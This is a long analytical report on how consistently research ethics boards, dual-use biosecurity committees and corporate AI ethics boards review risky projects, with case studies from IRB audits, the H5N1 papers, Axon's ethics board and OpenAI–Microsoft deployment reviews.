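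In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) examined board decisions more directly than most researchers have. They recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres and transcribed the discussion of 104 protocols. They also read each application and noted which of the Common Rule's ethical criteria applied to the study but were not adequately covered in the paperwork. They then checked whether anyone at the meeting had mentioned these criteria, which were the points the board most needed to raise.

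| Criterion | Reviews in which the board needed to raise it | Reviews in which nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Reducing risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 (13%) |

By contrast, the boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they asked questions about it or wanted changes.

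Board members may have considered a problem that they didn't discuss in a meeting. A reviewer may have settled it with the researchers beforehand, or decided that the risks were too obviously small to discuss. Lidz told Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that leaving some topics to staff would be fine if a board had a policy for it and the chair checked the results. He called the discussions thoughtful and serious, but said "they just sometimes don't cover everything." But the recorded boards were at leading institutions and their members knew about the recorder, so ordinary boards may well cover less when they aren't being recorded.

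Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) studied 61 institutions for a national commission. According to the National Academies' summary, they found that boards often changed consent forms, but the changed versions were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Yet 96% to 99% of the board members and researchers in the study agreed that review had protected subjects at least to some extent. Almost all the people who run or undergo a review can therefore believe it works even when the changes it most often makes bring no measurable improvement.

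Boards are perhaps drawn to consent forms because the forms are easy to fix. A board can rewrite a sentence in a meeting, and the researcher will usually accept the new version. Telling a colleague that a study's benefits don't justify its risks is more unpleasant, and there is no obvious compromise.

Refusals seem to be rare. In a 1984 study, one teaching hospital's board considered 168 new protocols in a year and rejected none. It deferred 13, of which researchers later revised nine successfully and dropped four. The board was unanimous in 97% of its decisions. A survey of political science departments found 181 projects that boards had cleared, 22 of them after changes, and no refusals. These figures do not prove that the boards were lax, because researchers may avoid submitting studies they expect a board to refuse, and a study dropped after a deferral does not count as a refusal. For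 the same reason, a company that reports only its refusals would undercount the deployments its reviewers stopped.

A review of already approved research gives a better sign of how many poor studies get through. In the mid-1990s the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had set up to investigate Cold War radiation research, examined 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Such studies would normally have passed a local board first. Two people read the documents for each study and rated it from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of these involved more than minimal risk. Some consent forms suggested that an experimental drug would help patients when this was highly unlikely.

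That 14% is a share of approved studies, so it is not a miss rate. About two thirds of the sample involved radiation, and the ratings were reviewers' opinions based on reading documents. Still, the study is one of the few attempts to check approvals after the fact, and a company could copy it cheaply by having outsiders rate a sample of the AI uses it has approved.

### Local judgement, or something worse

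Defenders of the boards can reasonably attribute much of this variation to local differences. Each institution has its own board partly so that members who know the local patients can apply general rules to them, so a board in a poor rural district and one at a rich city hospital should sometimes reach different conclusions. A weaker defence is that boards agree about the important things and disagree over wording. How well these explanations hold up depends on what the boards disagreed about.

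A lot of the disagreement is about wording. Most of the changes boards ask for are to consent forms, and whether a hospital uses one form or three may make little difference to the patient. But some differences that look like paperwork matter more. In the cystic fibrosis study, whether a child had a say in joining depended on which clinic the family attended.

Differences in risk ratings are harder to defend. The cystic fibrosis centres were specialist clinics treating the same disease under the same protocol, and it's difficult to think of a local condition that would turn the same study from minimal risk into high risk, though state law on genetic privacy might account for part of the difference. The ratings help decide whether a full board reviews the study and whether researchers can go ahead without consent. Reviewers disagree about risk even when a study involves no contact with patients.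 *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* describes a panel of IRB experts who commented on proposals to link and analyse existing records about people. One wrote that "some conservative institutions" might see more than minimal risk in a database with sensitive personal details, while others would see a routine collection of data. Another, reading the anonymous comments, was "surprised at how many respondents had no concerns."

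Disagreements over approval are the most serious and the least studied. The device in GAO's test had no local patients, and the three boards belonged to no hospital, so local knowledge cannot explain why one board found it very safe while a member of another considered it the riskiest proposal they had seen. Goldman and Katz tested local boards, but local conditions don't change whether a study's design is too flawed to answer its research question. In each case, at least one side was wrong. Boards quite possibly agree about approval most of the time, since most proposals are acceptable and boards approve nearly all of them. But the evidence of disagreement comes mainly from bad studies, which boards exist to stop.

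A single board's decisions also depend partly on chance. Sara Huston, who has served on a board in Chicago, told Kusterbeck that one study was heading for approval until she objected, just before the motion, that it looked more like a way for the institution to make money than like research. The board then opposed it. If she had missed that meeting, the study would presumably have gone ahead.

Huston also said that boards handled genomic data very inconsistently in the early 2010s, some too leniently and some too protectively, but now treat it much more alike after years of comparing notes at conferences and by word of mouth. This is one person's account, but it suggests that reviewers can become more consistent when many of them see similar cases and talk to each other.

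### One board for many hospitals

The US government responded to variation between boards mainly by having fewer of them review each study. The National Cancer Institute had already tried a less strict version by about 2002, in which a national board reviewed its trials and a local chair or subcommittee could then quickly accept the result. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. Since 2020 the health department has required the same for research it supports at more than one institution. According to GAO, the FDA was considering in 2022 how to apply a similar rule to the research it regulates.

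Much of the case for using a single board rested on cost and delay. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, looked for evidence that boards burden research and found it convincing only for studies that had to pass several local boards. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* notes that a single board may speed up approval, but researchers first have to choose one and get every institution to agree to hand over its review.

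A single board makes decisions consistent across sites, but not necessarily better. Suppose ten hospital boards independently review a bad study, and each misses 20% of bad studies, like the invented reviewers in the earlier calculations. On average two boards approve it, and it's almost certain that at least one refuses. If one board with the same miss rate decides for all ten hospitals, there is an 80% chance that the study runs nowhere and a 20% chance that it runs everywhere. The average is again two hospitals, but with local boards there is nearly always a refusal that the researchers have to deal with and other hospitals may hear about. When a single board misses the problem, there is no such warning. Real boards share some of their mistakes, so the old system's warning was weaker than in this example, but it was probably still useful.

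Some local boards still take a second look at centrally approved studies. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board at a health system in Wisconsin, told Kusterbeck that most of the protocols his board sees are now parts of larger trials overseen mainly by a central board. His members still read the science, and a couple of times they have questioned a study that had already passed at the national level. He doubts that every local board does the same, and thinks some may assume that a study with central approval must be ethical.

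Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of these boards. With fewer boards and one decision per study, the choice of board matters more, and a weak board can now do more damage than Coast could. Researchers will also have more trouble identifying weak boards, because most of the evidence that boards disagree came from many boards reviewing the same study.

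### What carries over to a company

An AI company's central review office is more like a single board than like the 31 cystic fibrosis boards, because one team sees most of the cases. The variation between hospitals is therefore a better guide to how differently two AI companies would treat the same government request than to how consistent one company would be. None of the studies described here gave the same board the same protocol twice, so they offer little evidence on whether a single team would make the same decision from one year to the next. British ethics authorities have sent one application to several committees as an exercise, but that also compares different committees.

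Three things make an ethics board's task easier than a company's: legal force, written criteria for approval, and a study protocol. The criteria include that researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits. Microsoft's three published effects determine which requests get a review, but not when a reviewer should refuse. A protocol sets out who will undergo which procedure and when, while a company reviewing a police or military request often has only a paragraph or two about what the customer hopes to do. Boards with all three advantages still disagreed on whether one study was minimal or high risk, so it would be surprising if company reviewers, without them, did much better on unfamiliar requests.

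The GAO test seems to apply most directly to company reviews of AI deployments, because it tested how boards handled unsupported claims. A customer who tells a company that its own lawyers have cleared a use is like the fictitious firm that said the FDA had cleared its device. Two of the boards did well because they asked for the evidence behind what they had read and could refuse to go on without it. FDA clearances appear in a public database, but an intelligence agency's legal opinion may be secret, and the company would then have to decide whether to take the agency's word.

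Informed consent, the one subject that boards in the recordings almost never skipped, is the part of their work that applies least to sensitive AI deployments. It has hardly any counterpart in national security work, where nobody asks travellers to sign a form before software compares their faces with a watch list. A company's reviewers are left with the questions those boards most often skipped, such as whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the burden falls on the right people, and who will watch for harm once the work starts. Perhaps reviewers with no forms to correct would spend more time on these questions. Lidz thought boards would if they handed the routine checks to staff, but nobody has tested this.

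## How well have committees screened research that could be misused?

A dual-use committee judges what others might later do with a study's results, while an ethics board mainly considers whether the study will harm its participants. The dual-use committee's job is much closer to that of an AI company's reviewers when an army or police force asks for a tool. Dual-use committees also deal with national security, and some of the evidence they see is secret. Most of the public record on these committees is American and concerns research on dangerous microbes.

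### How a project reaches a committee

For about ten years from 2015, a US university that took federal money for life sciences had to follow these steps:

1. The scientist checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including the most dangerous bird flu viruses.
2. If it did, the scientist checked whether the work might have any of seven listed effects.
3. A local committee, called an institutional review entity, decided whether the project was "dual use research of concern". This meant that someone could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, safety or national security.
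4. If it was, the institution wrote a plan for reducing the risk, and the agency funding the work had to approve the plan.

Four of the seven effects concern the microbe itself: making it more harmful, helping it resist drugs or escape detection, making it spread more easily, and changing which species it infects. The other three are weakening immunity or a vaccine, making a population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct microbe.

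In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a second review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could probably both spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. An HHS agency considering funding such work, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had to refer the proposal to a group of officials from across the department. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

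The departmental group could review only what an agency sent it, much as Microsoft's reviewers see only the requests that employees report.

### Two bird flu papers

The first of these rules came out of a dispute over two experiments. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. The NIH had funded the work, according to the *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). But the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, considered the risk of misuse only after the scientists had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

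In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised the journals to publish both H5N1 papers without the details that would let someone copy the viruses. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) argued that health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, but that not all of them needed those details.

That advice made sense only if somebody could decide who would receive the full versions. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) explains that no authority was able and willing to do this, because one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

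The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. By then the authors had revised their papers and explained some of their findings. The members also heard unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

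The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could help officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would see the United States as holding back useful health information. The minority concluded that Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted the findings would help surveillance soon, because the virus might evolve differently outside the laboratory.

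### Did the board contradict itself?

In March the board had different papers and more evidence than when it first decided, so the reversal alone does not show that it was inconsistent. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the members better understood why the work mattered for public health after his team explained that circulating viruses needed very few further mutations. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the unanimous vote on his paper is consistent with it. Even the six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper considered Kawaoka's less dangerous, because he had used less virulent strains.

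The options had probably changed too. In December the members could recommend redaction as a middle course, but by March nobody had found a workable way to share the full papers with selected readers. A member who thought the risk was the same as before might have switched from redaction to publication because the only alternative left was to suppress the paper.

All 18 members who voted on Fouchier's paper had the same revised manuscript and could question him, so new information does not explain their split. They disagreed on what seems to be a factual question, whether the airborne virus was also highly lethal. If two of the 18 were picked at random, there would be about a 47% chance that they had voted differently, close to the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

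The case also shows how much a decision can depend on what applicants put in the file. Before March, the authors had to explain points that their first manuscripts had evidently left unclear. Applicants will naturally supply the facts that support approval, and a board that can't inspect the laboratory notebooks has to rely on them to supply the facts that don't.

### How far experts agree on the same case

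There seems to be no good study of whether dual-use committees agree with each other, and nobody appears to have published tests like those done on ethics boards. Researchers have compared the way many boards handled the same protocol, and GAO has sent a fake protocol to three boards.

The closest evidence on how well committees screen such research is *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), which studies how reviewers' risk ratings of the same projects vary. It describes data on reviewers' judgment as critical to improving the process. Individual ratings are useful, but they may not predict a committee's decision, because members may settle their differences in discussion or one forceful member may persuade the rest. Two reviewers can also rate a project's risk differently and still agree that it should go ahead.

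Officials have disagreed about whether the rules were clear. HHS agencies had to refer a proposal if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. One expert interviewed for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) said the phrase could mean that the outcome was more likely than not, or that it was certain. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted that the wording left room for interpretation, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance for staff on when to refer a proposal.

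The wording sets a threshold for referral, and reviewers may interpret it differently. Two reviewers who both put the chance of creating a dangerous virus at 30% may still disagree about whether to refer the project.

### Three projects in five years

Between the start of the 2017 rules and September 2022, the departmental group reviewed three proposals. All three involved influenza and came from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. GAO found that two of them had first received funding in 2013 and had then stopped under a government pause on such research that began in 2014. The group approved both in 2018.

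The group found the third proposal acceptable if the researchers took extra steps to reduce the risk. The NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. So the group rejected none of the proposals, but its review may have made the public safer.

Outsiders could not tell whether the group had judged these cases well, because HHS did not disclose its members, their qualifications or how they applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this kind of research. That is a serious reason to withhold names, but a weaker one to withhold members' fields of expertise. GAO recommended that HHS publish non-sensitive information of that sort and set a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated". *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, from CIDRAP, an infectious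 disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes another GAO report, which found that HHS still did not routinely publish key details of risks and safeguards.

The more troubling question is how many proposals should have reached the group but did not, and nobody seems to have counted them. The closest evidence concerns the local dual-use review and comes from *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), which surveyed people at US institutions.

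Of 350 respondents, 123 (35%) said their workplace did what they considered dual-use research of concern. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, and the dual-use rules did not cover the same research as the 2017 review, so the figure cannot show how many proposals the department should have seen.

Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report research that could be misused. This is probably because large universities do more risky work and also hire more safety staff. Bigger teams may also notice projects that smaller ones would miss, in which case some institutions that reported none were doing such research without recognising it.

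### A coronavirus in Boston

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid coronavirus they had made by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein on the original pandemic strain. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. People could argue about whether the scientists had enhanced anything, because the hybrid was deadlier than one parent but less deadly than the other.

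The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. An official at the NIH institute that funds much of this research said the university should have told the institute about it. University officials replied that the federal rules did not apply because the study was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The study's paper acknowledged federal grants, but the university said these had paid for tools and methods, not the experiment.

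The university had a plausible argument under the rules as written. The coronavirus was not among the 15 agents that triggered the local dual-use review. The 2017 review applied to proposals for HHS funding and covered only pathogens likely to be highly virulent in people. Days after the dispute began, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the NSABB was proposing to extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it has caused an enormous number of deaths because it infects so many.

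Local approval was a poor substitute because a biosafety committee mainly considers whether the laboratory can contain the virus and protect its workers. It can be right about that without ever discussing whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk of making the virus. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it treated a security team's approval of a military customer's network as approval of what the customer planned to do.

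The scientists and their university had to decide whether the federal rules applied to their experiment. The government disagreed with their decision but learned of it only when the results were public.

### Are there few referrals because there are few dangerous projects?

Defenders of the system can argue that three referrals is about the right number. The NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of experiments that give microbes new abilities were risky enough to need extra review. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not typically fund, or had not funded, work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, so nearly all of it would come from the NIH. The NIH institute that made the three referrals had told its staff to include doubtful cases, and it had a program officer and then a committee check proposals. Scientists who knew the rules may also have designed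 experiments that fell well outside them.

Scientists have also raised a fair concern about the burden of review. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (2023), a reply to proposals for wider review, warned that unless the government clearly defined which experiments needed review, "abundant unnecessary review will obstruct critical research."

The number of projects the government flagged has depended heavily on the definition it used. Under the 2014 pause, the NIH identified 21 projects on influenza and two coronaviruses. Under the 2017 rules, the department reviewed three. In 2025, 40 were suspended after President Trump ordered a new pause, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy that followed. About half of those concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These figures are not strictly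 comparable, because the pauses covered projects already under way and the 2017 rules mostly covered new proposals, but the amount of dangerous research surely did not vary this much. If most of the tuberculosis projects were harmless, the wider definition produced many false refusals.

Agencies may have referred few projects because few were dangerous or because they failed to recognise dangerous ones. Someone has to review the projects that nobody referred to find out which, and neither the 2012 rules nor the later ones required that before 2026.

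Some evidence suggests that committees missed cases. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* noted in 2014 that scientists were doing and publishing research that met the dual-use definition, and that a journal was often the final filter. On several occasions an editor had persuaded authors to remove or change details. Turning these cases into a rate would require knowing how many papers the editors had screened and how many risky ones they let through. Editors also see a paper only after the scientists have made the microbe, so they can at most keep the method out of print.

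British funders began checking grant applications for possible misuse in 2005, which is a better point to intervene. But *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (2014) found little public explanation of how anyone carried out such assessments, although many bodies had called for them. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether a funder reported few worrying applications because there were few or because its staff didn't look carefully.

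### New rules, and a check on the "no" answers

In May 2024 the White House replaced the separate dual-use and pandemic pathogen rules with one policy covering more agents. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's oversight, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

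Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy, which the NIH (2025) planned to apply from May 6, 2025. COGR, an association of research institutions, told them to act quickly to find projects that the old rules had exempted, such as those using tiny amounts of listed toxins. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and stopped funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a microbe more dangerous in specified ways. In June the NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

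The replacement came more than a year later, on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. Work with any microbe or biological toxin can now trigger review if it could have one of the same seven effects and cause serious harm to society. The government will not fund research that aims at such a result or has a "substantial risk" of producing it. Research that merely has the potential to do so can go ahead after review if the reviewers find that it does not belong in the banned group. Reviewers therefore have to decide how likely an outcome is, the kind of judgment people disagreed about when interpreting "reasonably anticipated". The new policy does at least define "potential", as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial.

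The process still begins with the scientist, who must now state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. A local committee of at least five qualified people, none with a conflict of interest, then helps assess the risks and benefits of any doubtful project. A named official certifies the university's applications. The funding agency checks the scientists' answers and sends potential cases to a single federal board, which should reply within 90 days.

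Under the older rules, scientists who reported a risk were asked to help write a plan for managing it. Now a scientist who reports one may lose the project, which is a reason to answer "no" when asked about risks. To discourage false answers, the government can withdraw funding and bar an offender from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It can do the same to people who fail to recognise and report risky research that arises unexpectedly.

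The federal board may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, chosen at random. This is the first measure in these rules aimed directly at cases that nobody refers. Suppose scientists submit 1,000 "no" answers, of which 10 are wrong, and the auditors recognise every wrong answer they see. If they check 250, they will find two or three on average, with about a 6% chance of finding none. If they check 20, the chance of finding none is about 82%, and the government could easily conclude that scientists' answers were reliable. The policy sets no minimum number of audits, so their value depends on how many the board does.

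The new rules would only partly settle a dispute like the one in Boston. A university that takes federal life sciences money must now check all its projects, whoever pays for them, and report the risky ones to its main funder once a year. The federal board reviews only projects that the government is considering funding. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to do something similar.

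Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. Lipsitch expects it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are so broad that stopping the work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Agencies had until about November 17, 2026 to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed the policy among those to watch, and the projects the NIH had flagged were still on hold.

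Agency heads can ask the federal board to finish a review within 30 days if the research is critical to national security or responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency. They can do so only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The officials who want the research therefore have to judge the main question before the board starts its review, and the board then has a third of the usual time to disagree with them.

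## What have company AI ethics boards stopped or failed to stop?

Companies write the rules for their own AI ethics boards, whereas research ethics boards and dual-use committees mostly work under government rules. A company board can stop a harmful use only if someone brings it the case, the members object, and managers act on the objection. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff report 90% of the uses the company ought to refuse, reviewers object to 80% of those, and managers heed 90% of the objections. The company then stops about 65% of the bad uses (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), and 35% go ahead even though reviewers miss only 20% of the bad uses they see. In practice, most of the failures that employees and former board members have described happened before reviewers saw the case or after they objected.

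### Boards that can refuse and boards that can only advise

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who build, use or regulate AI in companies, government agencies, universities and non-profits. Eight worked at organisations with an algorithm review board.

| Sector | Can the board refuse? | How the organisation measures the board's success |
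|---|---|---|
| Government | No | Not specified |
| Technology | No | Not yet decided |
| Health | No | Not specified |
| Health | Yes, by majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Yes, by unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
| Health | Yes, the co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews done and their outcomes |
| Finance | Yes, by consensus | Overdue findings that still need fixing |
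| Finance | Yes, by consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards could stop a project, and all five were in health or finance. The board at the only technology company could not, though one board is weak evidence about the sector.

When Hadley and colleagues asked what makes internal governance work, ten of the 17 interviewees named a good fit with the organisation's existing procedures. Banks already employed people to check the risk of their financial models, so a board for AI was a small addition. Six named support from senior leaders. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 13, was the conflict with profit. Review costs money and slows development, and a few interviewees expected review staff to be vulnerable in an economic downturn.

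Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success, and none gave a threshold for it. The finance board that measures success by the absence of public failures would get a perfect score if it caught every dangerous model, if no dangerous model ever came up, or if nobody outside the bank noticed the damage. One interviewee said that responsible AI staff are often among the first to lose their jobs because the usual performance measures don't count the problems they prevent.

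These boards mostly reviewed tools that their own organisation was building or using, so their work is closer to a release review than to a decision about what a police force may do with a product.

### Persuading the product team

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied people who try to get technology companies to act on ethical concerns. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams, and spent about 40 hours at talks and industry events. Most of the ethics staff seem to have had no authority to require changes. Product managers controlled the money and the schedule, so the ethics staff had to persuade them.

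Some ethics staff became good at persuading product teams. One interviewee very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead. Ethics staff also had more success when a team consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them after training a model and shortly before launching it, when taking the advice meant missing a deadline.

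Companies rewarded employees for meeting numerical targets, and ethics staff had trouble quantifying their results. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement said his group had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to do that. His team also had three bosses in three months, so he had little way of learning what earlier staff had tried.

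Ethics staff tended to work closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so the most careful teams probably got the most review. One director outside the ethics teams said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness staff and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

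Ali and colleagues heard mainly from people whose advice managers ignored, and some of that advice may have been poor. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure includes auditors who had this happen only once, so the share of recommendations that organisations ignored could be much lower.

### Google's outside council

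Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, presented it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) as a complement to the company's internal reviews. According to Time, Google wanted the council's eight members to advise it on questions such as face recognition and algorithmic bias.

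One member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on March 30. On April 1 thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over comments about transgender people and immigration. The council lasted nine days. Google closed it on April 4, Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reported.

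The council's well-known failure was over its membership. It can hardly have had time to judge any AI uses, so it provides almost no evidence about whether outsiders judge them well. Its quick closure does illustrate how little protects a board that exists only because a company wants it. By contrast, a US university that wants to do federally funded research on people can't respond to a dispute about its review board by doing without one.

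### Axon's drone

Axon, an American company, makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers could only advise. The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot in spring 2022.

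The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report. On June 2, 2022, about nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a different plan. It planned to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video, to respond to mass shootings. Axon had not consulted the board about this use, although it had committed to doing so.

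MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, had told the Associated Press that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement.

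Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who left had not. These members had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but they would not accept Axon rushing ahead with a far broader plan while they were urging it to wait. A vote on one proposal is of little use if managers can replace it with another without consulting the board again.

Smith responded that Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to Futurism. The resignations therefore stopped the project, at least for a while, which the vote had not done. But the board lost most of its members, and resigning could work only once. The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. That purchase is different from putting armed drones in schools, but it gives little reason to think Axon had lost interest in drones.

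### Axon's face recognition, six years later

The same board had its clearest success in 2019, when its first report found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras and Axon agreed not to add it. Rick Smith said then that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

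In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Police1 and Malwarebytes reported that about 50 officers wore them, and that the software compared the faces of people within roughly four feet with a police list of 6,341 people. A separate list held 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers did not learn of any matches during their shifts, and staff checked the results afterwards at the station. The police and Axon said the system would delete images that matched nobody.

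The trial was narrower than a full launch because a false match could not lead an officer to stop someone on the spot. Rick Smith called it "early-stage field research". Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press that Axon was moving forward without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Smith described the 2019 decision as "not yet", which left the question open, much as Microsoft's "premature" did. The board's advice kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for six years, but most of the board had resigned by the time Axon returned to the question.

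### Bing in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 account of its safety work, Microsoft said the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. Models that reached certain levels of capability needed a review before their "first release or downstream deployment". The review did not concern who the customers were.

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a new chatbot for its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that some colleagues believed the test contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the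 chatbot more widely.

Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released, in early 2023. In its reply to the newspaper, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms and did not mention India.

Later evidence counts against the denial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led OpenAI's non-profit board to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board couldn't rely on Altman to keep it informed.

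By late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch, testers were publicly complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release. The complaints and Smith's statement could both be true if that assessment came after the Indian test.

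Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified for Musk's lawsuit about a separate episode. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer alleged Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which is probably the same episode. Musk's lawyers had an incentive to present it in the worst light, but Murati was under oath.

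As in the undercover test of research ethics boards, further review was supposedly unnecessary because somebody else had already cleared the project. An OpenAI employee could at least have checked that claim with the lawyers.

### What companies say they refused or narrowed

Most accounts of successful review come from the companies themselves, including Microsoft's descriptions of its face recognition refusals and radiology safeguards. Microsoft chose which cases to describe and did not name the customers, so outsiders can't ask them whether the review changed anything. The police agency might have had its own reasons to drop face recognition at traffic stops.

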